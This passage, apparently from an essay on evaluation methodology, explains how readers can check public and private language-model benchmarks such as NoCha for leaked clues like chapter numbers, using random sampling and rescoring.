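If the makers report none of this but the items are public, a reader can learn a lot in an hour. The reader can search the file for "chapter" and, if the prompt is available, check whether it required the generator to fill in chapter numbers next to each item. The reader can also check 59 items chosen at random, preferably from 59 different documents. If none contains a clue, that is enough to show that the rate is below 5%. At a rate of 5%, clues could add at most five points to a model's score, and only if the model would otherwise get every affected item wrong. If the affected items are no harder than the rest, a model that would otherwise score 80% could gain at most one point.

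If the benchmark's makers have also published the models' answers, the reader can remove the affected items and recalculate the scores, as the *BioEVAL* team did.

Private benchmarks are harder to check. Karpinska and colleagues released only the part of NoCha about classic novels. They keep the rest private because the novels are under copyright and they don't want companies to train models on the claims. Readers can inspect a public sample like this one, but it may not represent the rest. For the private items, the best option is to ask the makers to search for "chapter" and publish the count, which wouldn't reveal any claims.
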